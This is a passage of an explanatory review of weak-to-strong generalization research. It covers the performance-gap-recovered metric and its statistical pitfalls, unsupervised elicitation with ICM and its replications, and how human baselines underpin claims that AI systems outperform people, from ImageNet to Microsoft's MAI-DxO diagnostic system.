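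A student model can also draw on knowledge it already has. In the best-known experiments on this, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used small language models to teach much larger ones from the GPT-4 family (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2023). Each small model first learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new examples for the large one.

The students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting, but the performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often closed more than half of the gap between their teacher and the same large model trained on correct labels. On chess puzzles, students closed more than 40 percent of the gap when the teacher was not much smaller than the student, but almost none with the smallest teachers. In predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, students usually closed only about 10 percent.

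Burns and colleagues explain the gains as *elicitation*. The large models had already learned a great deal about the subject from their original training text, so the labels only had to indicate which task to perform, and even imperfect labels can do that.

One objection is that the original training text probably included people's answers to similar questions, which would make the knowledge unusually easy to bring out. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this with an experiment on images. The teacher was AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6 percent accuracy. The student used DINO, a network that had learned from images without labels. The student reached 64.2 percent accuracy when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9 percent when trained on correct labels. In the first case, AlexNet was the only source of labels, so the student's advantage over AlexNet came from DINO's better way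 of representing images.

Students did better still when Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewarded confident predictions, even when these contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap closed on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. The method could lower performance when the teacher and the student were close in size.

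The teacher may also have information that the student lacks. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) ask how a student that is right 60 percent of the time could reach 75 percent by learning from a teacher that is right 70 percent of the time. Their figures are illustrative, and the made-up counts below show one way this could happen on 100 questions.

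| Who is right before training | Questions | Student right after training |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 45 | 45 |
| Only the student | 15 | 12 |
| Only the teacher | 25 | 18 |
| Neither | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75 |

The student still answers most of the questions it got right before training, and it learns to answer most of those the teacher got right. This works only because the two make different mistakes. If the teacher had also answered all 60 questions the student got right, combining their correct answers would give at most 70. Any further gain would have to come from questions that neither had answered correctly.

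Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 of the same language tasks. On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1 percent to 82.5 percent after they learned from the labels of teachers that were 79.2 percent accurate. With correct labels, the students reached 86.3 percent.

To find out where the gain came from, Goel and colleagues compared the weaker teacher with a version of the student trained on correct labels. On questions that only this version answered correctly, the student trained by the teacher was right 71.9 percent of the time. They attribute this to elicitation, since the teacher got those questions wrong. On questions that only the teacher answered correctly, the student it trained was right 42.2 percent of the time, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the teacher.

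Elicitation seems to have mattered much more overall. The published averages imply that the first group made up about 10 percent of the questions and the second about 3 percent, so they contributed roughly 7 points and 1 point to the student's accuracy. Even the 1 point may overstate the teacher's contribution, because the tasks had two possible answers and a student could get some of these questions right through chance differences between training runs.

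The students gained more on tasks where their initial mistakes differed from the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 once Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models.

### What the theory assumes

Random noise is easy to average away, but a teacher model repeats the same mistake whenever it labels the same input. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain how a student model can correct such mistakes. Their example is a crude rule for labeling film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and gives no label if the counts are equal.

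Correcting the teacher's wrong labels, which the paper calls *pseudolabel correction*, works as follows:

1. The rule mislabels a positive review that mentions a horrible villain. It would label the review correctly if the writer had mentioned an incredible villain instead.
2. A student that responds to the meaning of a review usually gives the same answer to both versions.
3. If the student copies the wrong label for the first version, it will probably get the second version wrong too, and so disagree with a correct training label.
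4. If mislabelled reviews have enough correctly labelled neighbours of this kind, the student fits the training labels best by getting most of both groups right.

Similar reasoning explains *coverage expansion*, in which the student does well on examples the teacher left unlabelled. A review with neither word can still be close in meaning to many reviews that have one.

The guarantee requires the teacher to label correctly more than half of the examples it covers in each class. Groups of mislabelled or unlabelled examples must also have enough suitable neighbours, a property called *expansion*. The student must treat most neighbours alike and fit the teacher's labels fairly well, but it must not be able to fit them perfectly. For example, a student that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the teacher's rule, including its mistakes. Lang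 and colleagues proved that their expansion condition for correcting labels fails whenever the student could reproduce all the teacher's labels.

They tested the theory on film reviews from IMDb, with a student that used a pretrained model's representation of each review. The table shows the student's worst result over five training runs, for reviews that the rule had labelled.

| Type of review | Teacher's error | Limit on student's error from the theory | Student's error |
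|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The theory guaranteed an improvement only for negative reviews, and the student improved only on those. This is encouraging, but it is one small test, and the researchers estimated expansion with a shortcut because calculating it exactly was impractical.

For tasks where the answer is a number, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a simpler result:

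student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

The teacher's error, the student's error, and the gap between their predictions are all measured as average squared differences. If the teacher's error is 10 and the student's predictions differ from the teacher's by 3, the student's error is at most 7.

Suppose the true relationship is a straight line, and the student model can only fit straight lines. The teacher's predictions wiggle around the true line and are also too steep overall. The student fits the straight line closest to these predictions. This removes the wiggle, which a straight line can't reproduce, but keeps the wrong slope, which it can. The student therefore differs from the teacher by exactly the wiggle.

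The proof's main assumptions are that the student finds the best fit to the teacher's predictions, that the true answer is among the functions the student can learn, and that those functions form a *convex* set, meaning a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. If the student can learn every linear function of its features, as in the straight-line example, the inequality becomes an equality. The gain then cannot exceed the part of the teacher's error that the student cannot express.

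In experiments on simulated data and three sets of molecular measurements, the gain was close to the disagreement, but the assumptions held only approximately. For the best student on one molecular dataset, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.90, but the actual error was 1.07. The theorem also does not cover classification, which most of the tests discussed so far involve.

A student model's disagreement with its teacher is not by itself evidence of improvement. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the models, making the one with the better representation the teacher, the amount of disagreement matched the accuracy the student lost. Evaluators who see a model depart from its training labels therefore need an independent reason to think the model is right.

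### Students learn errors that they can predict

Imagine two teachers that sort customers' messages into complaints and other messages, each with 80 percent accuracy. One mislabels a random 20 percent of messages. The other mislabels every sarcastic message, 20 percent of the total, and labels the rest correctly. A student that can recognise sarcasm and has plenty of examples will end up roughly as follows.

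| | Teacher with random errors | Teacher that misreads sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Student's accuracy | Nearly 100% | About 80% |
| Student's score on a test labelled by its own teacher | About 80% | Nearly 100% |

The first student learns the correct label for every kind of message, because each kind is labelled correctly more often than not. The second learns to give sarcastic messages the wrong label. On a test labelled by the same teacher, the second student would score higher than the first, even though it is less accurate.

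A student can even become less accurate than its teacher. If the second teacher misread only 60 percent of sarcastic messages, it would be 88 percent accurate. Most sarcastic messages would still have the wrong label, so the student would learn to misread all of them and end up about 80 percent accurate.

Burns and colleagues tested this contrast on science questions, using simple classifiers built on a language model's internal features. Some of the teachers used only part of the features available to the student, so the student could predict their mistakes, and it became barely more accurate than those teachers. A student trained on equally accurate labels with random errors became much more accurate than its labels. The researchers also added random errors to the labels of one of the predictable teachers. The student trained on those labels removed the random errors but kept the systematic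 ones, which brought it back to about that teacher's original accuracy.

In a more extreme version, they added a sentence to every question giving the teacher's answer, so that the student could easily copy it. The share of the gap that students closed fell from about 20 percent to almost zero. With the method that rewards confidence, it fell from about 80 percent to about 5 percent.

These results make it hard to apply the main weak-to-strong findings to human teachers. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, apparently because a small model's errors were hard for them to predict. People's errors may be easier for a language model to predict because it has learned from so much human writing. Burns and colleagues list this as one reason their results could overstate how well people can supervise more capable models.

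More training data helps when label errors are random but can hurt when they are predictable. A student model cannot learn to predict random errors, so extra examples only make the correct label clearer. When the teacher is also a model, its errors depend on the input, and a sufficiently flexible student can eventually learn them. Burns and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, a student trained simply to match such a teacher should imitate it perfectly and so be no more accurate than the teacher.

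The researchers saw signs of this within a single pass through the data. When students learned to predict people's preferences from a much smaller teacher's labels, their accuracy often rose at first and then fell. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have closed a further 15 percentage points of the gap. But the researchers could identify that moment only by checking the student against correct labels, which developers don't have when the teacher is their best source of labels.

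## When the ceiling is another trained model

In weak-to-strong experiments, the strong ceiling is the score of a second copy of the student, which researchers fine-tune (continue training on one task) with the dataset's own labels. As a formula, the performance gap recovered is

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (strong ceiling − teacher's score)

A student that does no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. Burns and colleagues, who introduced the measure, intended the ceiling to represent the larger model's full ability on the task. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper, notes that PGR usually lies between 0 and 1, but the formula allows values outside that range.

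The strong ceiling depends on the labels, data and settings of one training run, so it is a comparison point rather than a bound. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods only on smaller models and on eight of the language datasets. Most of their results are therefore free of tuning, but they did not search for the settings that would work best for the largest model.

Most students still score well below the ceiling. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used the small model GPT-2 to teach a 14-billion-parameter model. Their best method had a PGR of 0.65 on science questions, 0.35 on commonsense reading and 0.15 on yes-or-no questions about a passage. A PGR above 1 is therefore unusual enough to need an explanation.

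### How a small gap distorts the ratio

Suppose a teacher scores 70 percent, the ceiling is 80 percent and the student scores 82 percent. The PGR is 12/10, or 1.2. If the ceiling stays the same but the teacher scores 78 percent and the student 80.5 percent, the PGR is 2.5/2, or 1.25. The second PGR is higher, but the evidence that the student beat the ceiling is weaker. On a test of 1,000 items, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and the student's half-point lead is five items.

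If the three scores have independent errors, the standard error of the ratio is roughly

SE(PGR) ≈ √[SE(student)² + PGR² × SE(ceiling)² + (PGR − 1)² × SE(teacher)²] / (ceiling − teacher)

| | Teacher at 70% | Teacher at 78% |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between teacher and ceiling | 10 points | 2 points |
| PGR | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| Standard error of PGR | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| Approximate 95% interval | 0.8 to 1.6 | −0.8 to 3.3 |

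The approximation is unreliable when the gap is about the same size as the gap's error, but it still shows that the second ratio means very little. The first ratio does not prove that the student beat the ceiling either.

A paired comparison is more sensitive, because both models answer the same items. Suppose the task has two possible answers and the models disagree on 100 of the 1,000 items. The student is right on 60 of those and the ceiling model on 40. The student's lead is 2 points, with a standard error of about √100/1,000, or 1 point. If the models disagreed on 300 items and split them 160 to 140, the lead would be the same but the standard error would be about 1.7 points.

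One student's PGR fell from 1 to 0.76 when researchers used a larger test. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the student and the ceiling both solved 19.6 percent of 500 mathematics problems, and the teacher solved 11.4 percent. On 5,000 problems, the student solved 17.6 percent, the ceiling 20.1 percent and the teacher 9.3 percent. The PGR fell because the student's score dropped by two points while the ceiling's rose by half a point. The paper attributes the fall to the teacher's lower score, but a lower teacher score raises the PGR of a student that is below the ceiling.

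*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found no meaningful insight in the differences in PGR between teachers and reported accuracy instead. Papers that report a PGR should at least include the three accuracies used to calculate it.

### Other causes of a PGR above 1

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| The gap between teacher and ceiling is small | Report raw accuracies, with an interval for the student's lead over the ceiling |
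| The dataset's labels contain errors | Have experts relabel a sample of training and test items |
| The researchers tuned the ceiling poorly | Retune it, trying as many settings as they tried for the student |
| The student is an ensemble and the ceiling is a single model | Build an equally large ensemble of ceiling models, or score one student |
| The student had an extra training step or extra information | Give the ceiling model the same |

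Errors in the dataset's labels can harm the ceiling model more than the student. The ceiling model trains on the errors directly, but they reach the student only through a small teacher, which may be unable to learn them. If the errors are systematic, the difference appears in the scores only when the test labels contain fewer of them than the training labels.

Unequal tuning can produce a lead by chance. If equally good students vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the best of 20 will on average score about 1.3 points above their mean. A ceiling from a single run doesn't get this advantage. An ensemble has a different advantage because voting removes some of each member's random mistakes, whatever labels the members learned from.

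In experiments on predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the replies, without showing it which ones people had chosen. This extra step improved the student, but it also improved models trained on correct labels, so they gave the ceiling model the same step. PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

### Reported cases

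EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the weak-to-strong experiments with openly available models, using one with 0.5 billion parameters to teach one with 8 billion. PGR was positive on 21 of 25 datasets. The group excluded the other four because the teacher, student and ceiling all had nearly perfect scores on them. It also tried changing the training objective, relabelling the data with the student's own answers and filtering out suspicious labels, but none of these consistently improved results. Rewarding confident predictions did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, which is only weak evidence that it typically helps (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another).

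EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, any lead the ceiling model still has comes from what it learned from the correct labels, and elicitation alone can't be expected to reach a PGR of 1.

Computer vision seems to offer clearer cases of students exceeding the ceiling. In *Vision Superalignment*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) report that their method surpasses fine-tuning a strong model on whole datasets, but the students that did this learned from both the correct labels and the teacher's predictions.

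| Training signal for the larger model | ImageNet (everyday objects) | iNaturalist (species) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's predictions only | 82.51% | 71.99% |
| Correct labels only | 83.53% | 75.28% |
| Both | 83.86% | 76.03% |

When the student learned from the teacher's predictions alone, its PGR was about 0.68 on ImageNet and 0.58 on iNaturalist. On CIFAR-100, another image collection, all five students that learned only from a teacher also scored below the same models trained on correct labels. The gains from using both the teacher's predictions and correct labels show that a model can score higher than it does with correct labels alone. A teacher's predictions carry extra information, such as which wrong categories an image resembles. However, these gains don't show that a weak teacher can replace correct labels.

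A closer case involves reward models, which score chatbot replies so that developers can train a chatbot to give replies people prefer. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained students from two model families on six datasets of paired replies, three on helpfulness and three on harmlessness. Their method, ANCHOR, penalises the student when its internal representation of a reply drifts from the one it had before this training.

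On new pairs from the dataset they had trained on, ANCHOR students scored an average of 0.11 points above the ceiling, while ordinary students scored 1.01 points below it. The 12 differences behind ANCHOR's average range from 2.5 points above the ceiling to 3.2 points below, so the average has a standard error of about 0.5 points and the result is a tie. The paper's tables are also inconsistent for one student, whose PGR is 98 percent in one table but works out at 122 percent from the other. With the lower figure, the average lead is less than 0.07 points. A fairer test would train the ceiling model with the anchoring penalty too, but Le and colleagues do not report one.

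They also tested the students on datasets that the students had not trained on, a change known as *preference shift*. ANCHOR students scored on average 5.45 points below a different ceiling, the score of a model trained on the new dataset's own labels. Models trained on the original dataset's correct labels also fell short of this ceiling, by 5.22 points, so the teacher's imperfect labels account for only 0.23 points of the shortfall.

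The choice of ceiling can change a student's PGR substantially. One Llama student, trained on a teacher's labels for the HelpSteer3 dataset, scored 61.15 percent on another dataset, Anthropic Helpful, where its teacher scored 52.96 percent. The same base model scored 60.98 percent on Anthropic Helpful after training on HelpSteer3's correct labels, and 72.64 percent after training on Anthropic Helpful's own correct labels. The student's PGR is 1.02 if the ceiling is 60.98 percent and 0.42 if it is 72.64 percent.

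Some of the shortfall may come from differences in what the datasets count as a better reply, rather than from a loss of skill. People compared the replies in Anthropic Helpful, while the preferences in UltraFeedback, another helpfulness dataset, come from GPT-4's evaluations. Preferred replies also differ in length, averaging 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful.

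In the same study, a Qwen teacher scored 87.97 percent on one harmlessness dataset and the ceiling model scored 88.05 percent, a difference of one test pair out of 1,222. A student trained to be confident scored 89.20 percent, so its PGR was 1,537 percent. A student trained with another method, SEAM, had a PGR of about 4,200 percent, but on a second harmlessness dataset it scored 8.5 points below its teacher.

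PGR can be high even when the student does worse than its teacher. When Le and colleagues trained Qwen models on HelpSteer3 and tested them on Anthropic Helpful, the teacher scored 59.43 percent, the ceiling model trained on HelpSteer3's correct labels scored 58.40 percent, and the ANCHOR student scored 56.82 percent. Because the student and the ceiling both scored below the teacher, PGR's numerator and denominator are both negative and their ratio is 2.5.

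### Matching the ceiling without a teacher

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the teacher altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a pretrained language model label a dataset itself and then fine-tunes the model on those labels. It looks for the set of labels with the highest value of

α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

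The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels express a single idea the model understands. Giving every example the same label would also make the labels predictable, so the second term penalises contradictions, such as calling two different answers to a sum correct. The constant α, initially 50, balances the two terms.

Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM searches step by step:

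1. It labels a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the existing ones.
3. It resolves any contradictions, changing earlier labels if that improves the total.
4. It keeps the result if the total rises. If the total falls, it keeps the result only some of the time, and less often as the search goes on.

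The table compares models trained on these labels with the same models trained on other labels. In the mathematics task, the model judges whether a solution is correct. In TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite misconceptions, it judges whether an answer is true. In Alpaca, it picks the more helpful and harmless of two replies.

| Task | Trained on the dataset's labels | Trained on crowdsourced human labels | ICM |
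|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.1% | – | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | – | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | – | 79.7% |

ICM came within about a point of the ceiling on three tasks but did not exceed it. On Alpaca it beat human supervision, but each training label came from one person and each test label was the majority view of four, so the human-trained model learned from noisier labels than the ones used to test it. The 2.5-point lead is also less certain than the reported variation between training runs (0.6 to 0.7 points) suggests. With 933 test items, each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the lead could be due to chance unless a paired comparison rules that out.

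The blog task gives stronger evidence of superhuman ability because the correct answers came from the bloggers' own profiles rather than annotators' guesses. Five annotators were right about 60 percent of the time on 100 test pairs, so ICM's accuracy is well above theirs even with a generous allowance for sampling error.

Wen and colleagues at first thought their results were too good to be true. They reran the experiments using files with the labels removed, and one team member reproduced the findings with a different model and different code. They also found that ICM's labels worked much better as examples in the model's prompt than equally accurate labels with random errors, so the model's tolerance of noise cannot explain the result.

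They then used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant. According to a separate reward model, this assistant was on average as good as one trained with professional-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the ICM reward model was 6 percent better than one trained on 512 human labels, but worse on average than one trained on 5,000.

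ICM can only bring out ideas that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance on it. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason: methods of this kind succeed when the model's prior closely approximates the process that produced the data. Wen and colleagues could not check whether the Llama models were originally trained on the test data, though these models scored close to chance without examples.

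### Later tests of the result

In 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including one of the original researchers, tried much simpler methods on the same datasets. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, they took a model's first guesses, removed contradictions and fine-tuned the model on what remained. On GSM8K and Alpaca, this nearly matched training on the datasets' labels. On Alpaca, even randomly labeled examples in the prompt worked about as well as correctly labeled ones, so this ceiling was not very hard to reach.

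The ceiling was also low. The original experiments used fewer than 3,000 training examples per task, but GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained on all of them, the score from training on the dataset's labels rose by about 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods mostly did not improve, and some fell to nearly chance. The group did not test ICM on the larger sets.

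They found problems with the other figures too. On TruthfulQA, the rule for avoiding contradictions grouped answers by whether they had the same true label, which may have revealed some of the labels. A stray space at the end of the prompts probably lowered some baselines. On the blog task, the untrained model scored about 75 percent, not 65, and the ceiling was about 78 percent, not 80. ICM's 79.7 percent closes about 95 percent of the original gap but more than 150 percent of the revised one. That comparison mixes two prompt formats, but it shows how much the result depends on the baseline.

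Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's performance with the official code, even after confirming the settings with the original team. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75 percent, then fell to 46 percent before it had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would require correct labels, as in weak-to-strong training.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual datasets are too easy because they have roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, every question has a definite answer, and no other feature stands out more than truth. They built datasets that lacked each of these properties and tested several methods, including one related to ICM that uses less compute. None did reliably well. On a set of political statements, most methods could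 sort the statements by political leaning but did poorly when prompted to identify the true ones.

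## Checking whether the human baseline measured human ability

On the blog task, models trained by ICM outscored a group of only five annotators. Whether the models would outscore people in general depends on who the annotators were, how much practice they had and how hard they tried. A *human baseline* is the score that a particular group of people got on a test under particular conditions. A different group or different conditions can change that score by more than the model's lead.

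### Questions to ask about a baseline

In 2025, Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models and called for more rigour and fuller reporting. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, covers similar ground. It asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were qualified and recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, advise researchers to match the trials that people and algorithms receive. An evaluator can turn this guidance into seven questions:

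1. Who were the people? Their skills should match the claim. If a developer claims that a model outperforms lawyers, law students are the wrong group.
2. How many took part? Extra test items make each person's score more precise, but only extra people can show how much people differ.
3. Did the researchers pay and train them? People with no reason to try may guess, and people new to a task lose marks while they learn its format.
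4. What tools, help and time did they have? A doctor without reference books works under a restriction that doctors don't normally face.
5. Did they get the same items as the model, with the same information about each one?
6. Did the researchers score both by the same rules? Human graders should not know which answers came from the model.
7. Does the figure describe the average person, the best person or a group? STREAM asks developers to justify the choice if it is neither the mean nor the measure they used for the model.

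Two baselines from 2026 show how far the answers can differ. *TasteVal*, which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, recruited 24 people with experience directly related to its tasks, from organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It paid each of them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts had the same computing budget, time limit and coding assistant as the models, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

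*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 424 online workers, paid £15 an hour. They answered an average of 18 items in 53 minutes, or about three minutes per item. They could look things up online and consult AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. This is a reasonable way to collect careful answers from a crowd, but the resulting score does not measure unaided human ability. A worker who relies heavily on a chatbot will score much like the chatbot, which would make a model's lead over people look smaller than it is.

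Developers often leave out the details needed to tell such baselines apart. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' spring 2025 reports with the STREAM criteria. Many of the recommended details appeared inconsistently, and a few were missing from all three.

Even a well-reported baseline measures what people did in the test, which may differ from what they can do. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* calls this the difference between performance and competence, a distinction it takes from the psychologist Chaz Firestone. Someone who knows the answer can still lose marks because the interface is confusing. Hu and Frank showed that extra task demands can also hide what a model is able to do.

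### The average person, the best person and the panel

Suppose three people each answer 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. The earlier formula for a majority of three gives their vote's accuracy:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

A model that is right 85 percent of the time beats each of the three panel members but scores almost five points below their vote. If the three always made the same mistakes, voting would not improve their score, and the model would beat the panel too. Real panels usually fall somewhere between these two cases, so researchers have to measure a panel's score because they can't calculate it from its members' scores alone.

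The top scorer's result is partly due to luck, and luck raises it more when more people take the test. If 20 people who would each get 80 percent right in the long run answer 100 questions, the top scorer will get about 87.5 percent on average. A model that would get 85 percent right in the long run would then appear to lose to the best human, although it is more accurate than all 20. Researchers can avoid this by picking the best person on one half of the questions and using that person's score on the other half.

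The TasteVal baseline is a milder case. At least two experts attempted each task, and the baseline uses the best attempt on each. If two experts are equally good and their results are normally distributed, the better of their two attempts will on average be about 0.56 standard deviations above their shared mean. A model that matches this baseline has therefore matched a composite of best attempts, which is harder than matching one expert. The comparison becomes easier for the model if its developers also keep the best of several attempts.

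The right human baseline depends on what the comparison is for. A hospital that has one doctor read each scan should compare a model with its typical doctor. If two doctors read each scan and a third settles disagreements, the hospital should compare the model with that whole procedure. An unqualified claim that a model exceeds human ability requires a comparison with the best people available, working with the help they would normally have.

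### Early claims that models had passed people

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds. In its main competition, a system made five guesses per photograph and scored a point if the reference label was among them. In 2015, Olga Russakovsky and colleagues published an estimate of 5.1 percent for human error on this task, and many people came to treat that figure as the human level.

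The ImageNet human baseline came from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images. A second person practised on 100 images, labelled 258, and had an error rate of 12.0 percent. The best system in the 2014 competition had an error rate of 6.7 percent, which was higher than the first person's but much lower than the second's.

In February 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94 percent and put "surpassing human-level performance" in their paper's title. The human baseline of 5.1 percent came from one person labelling 1,500 images. An error rate of 5.1 percent on that many images has a standard error of about 0.57 percentage points, so the network's lead of 0.16 points was too small to show that it was better than even that one person. He and colleagues cautioned that the result did not mean machine vision was better than human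 vision at recognising objects in general.

Shankar and colleagues measured human accuracy again in 2020, with five trained labellers and a year of work. Because a photograph can show several things and ImageNet's labels contain errors, they first had 40,000 images relabelled with every category that applied. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five people. On the 590 categories of objects (as opposed to animals, for example), people were still about 4 points more accurate than the best model. People also did equally well on ImageNetV2, a new test set made by the same method, while every model did worse on it. The 2015 announcement was therefore about five years early, at least for a comparison with well-trained people.

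Similar problems affected tests of language. Models passed the human score of 89.8 on SuperGLUE, a collection of reading and reasoning tasks, in early 2021. In 2023, Tedeschi and colleagues found that the human scores on SuperGLUE and on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, often came from people who answered only a small part of the test, while the models answered all of it. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions within SuperGLUE, the human score came from about 110 questions and the models' scores from more than 3,000. With 110 questions, a score near 90 percent has a margin of error of almost 6 points, which is larger than most of the leads in dispute.

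Tedeschi and colleagues also found that reports often omitted how the annotators were paid, trained or selected, and that leaderboards compared the best of many systems with ordinary annotators. They concluded that the claims of superhuman performance lacked a sound basis. A model may still have been better than people on some of these tasks, but the published comparisons could not show it.

The dispute over human parity in translation was about what the judges saw. Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced in 2018 that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. Bilingual crowd workers had rated translations one sentence at a time, and their ratings of the system and of professional translators did not differ significantly.

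Läubli, Sennrich and Volk repeated the comparison that year with professional translators as judges. The judges had no significant preference when they assessed how well isolated sentences conveyed the original meaning, but they preferred the human translations when they read whole documents. Some errors, such as a company's name changing from one sentence to the next, are visible only to someone reading the document. Toral and colleagues also found that half the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English, which made them easier to translate back. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translations were rated higher. The 2018 result supports a claim of parity on isolated sentences, as judged by crowd workers.

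### Microsoft's diagnostic system and general physicians

Microsoft's MAI-DxO makes a language model act as a panel of doctors who question a patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested it on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, releasing each case's details only on request. The most accurate setup solved 85.5 percent of the cases, according to Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. Microsoft compared the system with 21 practising physicians from the United States and Britain who had 5 to 20 years of experience.

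The comparison included a respectable number of physicians, but they did not work under clinical conditions. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a test on 56 cases in which the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The system, working within a budget, was right about four times as often and cost 19.1 percent less per case. The baseline measured how well general physicians could work alone and from memory on cases that a leading journal had published because they were hard.

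A second study, published in *Science* in October 2026, removed one of these restrictions. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) gives its headline result as more than twice the accuracy of general physicians. The fuller figures appear in a Korean news report, 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct on 304 journal cases |
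|---|---|
| General physicians without references | 22% |
| General physicians with textbooks and internet searches | 36% |
| MAI-DxO | 83% |

The physicians therefore scored 14 points higher with reference material, which cuts the system's advantage from a factor of 3.8 to a still large 2.3. On records of emergency admissions, which are closer to a generalist's ordinary work, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

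The physicians still worked individually. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, adds that specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult, and that neither took part. It attributes much of the improvement to stronger underlying language models and a further gain to Microsoft's panel method.

A rough calculation shows why the missing teams matter. If three generalists were each independently right on 36 percent of cases, and anyone with the right diagnosis always persuaded the others, the team would fail only when all three were wrong. It would therefore be right on 1 − 0.64³, or 74 percent of cases. Five such doctors would reach 89 percent. Real teams would do worse, because some cases are too hard for everyone and the doctor who is right doesn't always win the argument. Even so, a team might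 score well above the 36 percent its members score alone, and specialists would probably start from a higher score.

The two studies support the claim that MAI-DxO diagnoses difficult recorded cases much better than a general physician working alone, even one with a search engine. Neither study compares MAI-DxO with the doctors a hospital would send those patients to. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

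### The claim that AI alone outperforms doctors

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argued that language models already surpass physicians at gathering information from patients, diagnosing disease, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic conditions. They also predicted that AI working alone would do better than physicians who use AI. Neal Khosla runs the company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai Health and OpenAI.

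Some of their evidence holds up better against the seven questions than it first appears to. In one study that Medical Economics describes, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct final diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while a group of 20 internists did so in 15.9 percent of a 302-case subset. The difference in cases can't account for the gap in scores. The model was right on about 226 cases, and even if those included all 75 that the internists never saw, it would still have been right on 151 of the shared 302, or 50 percent.

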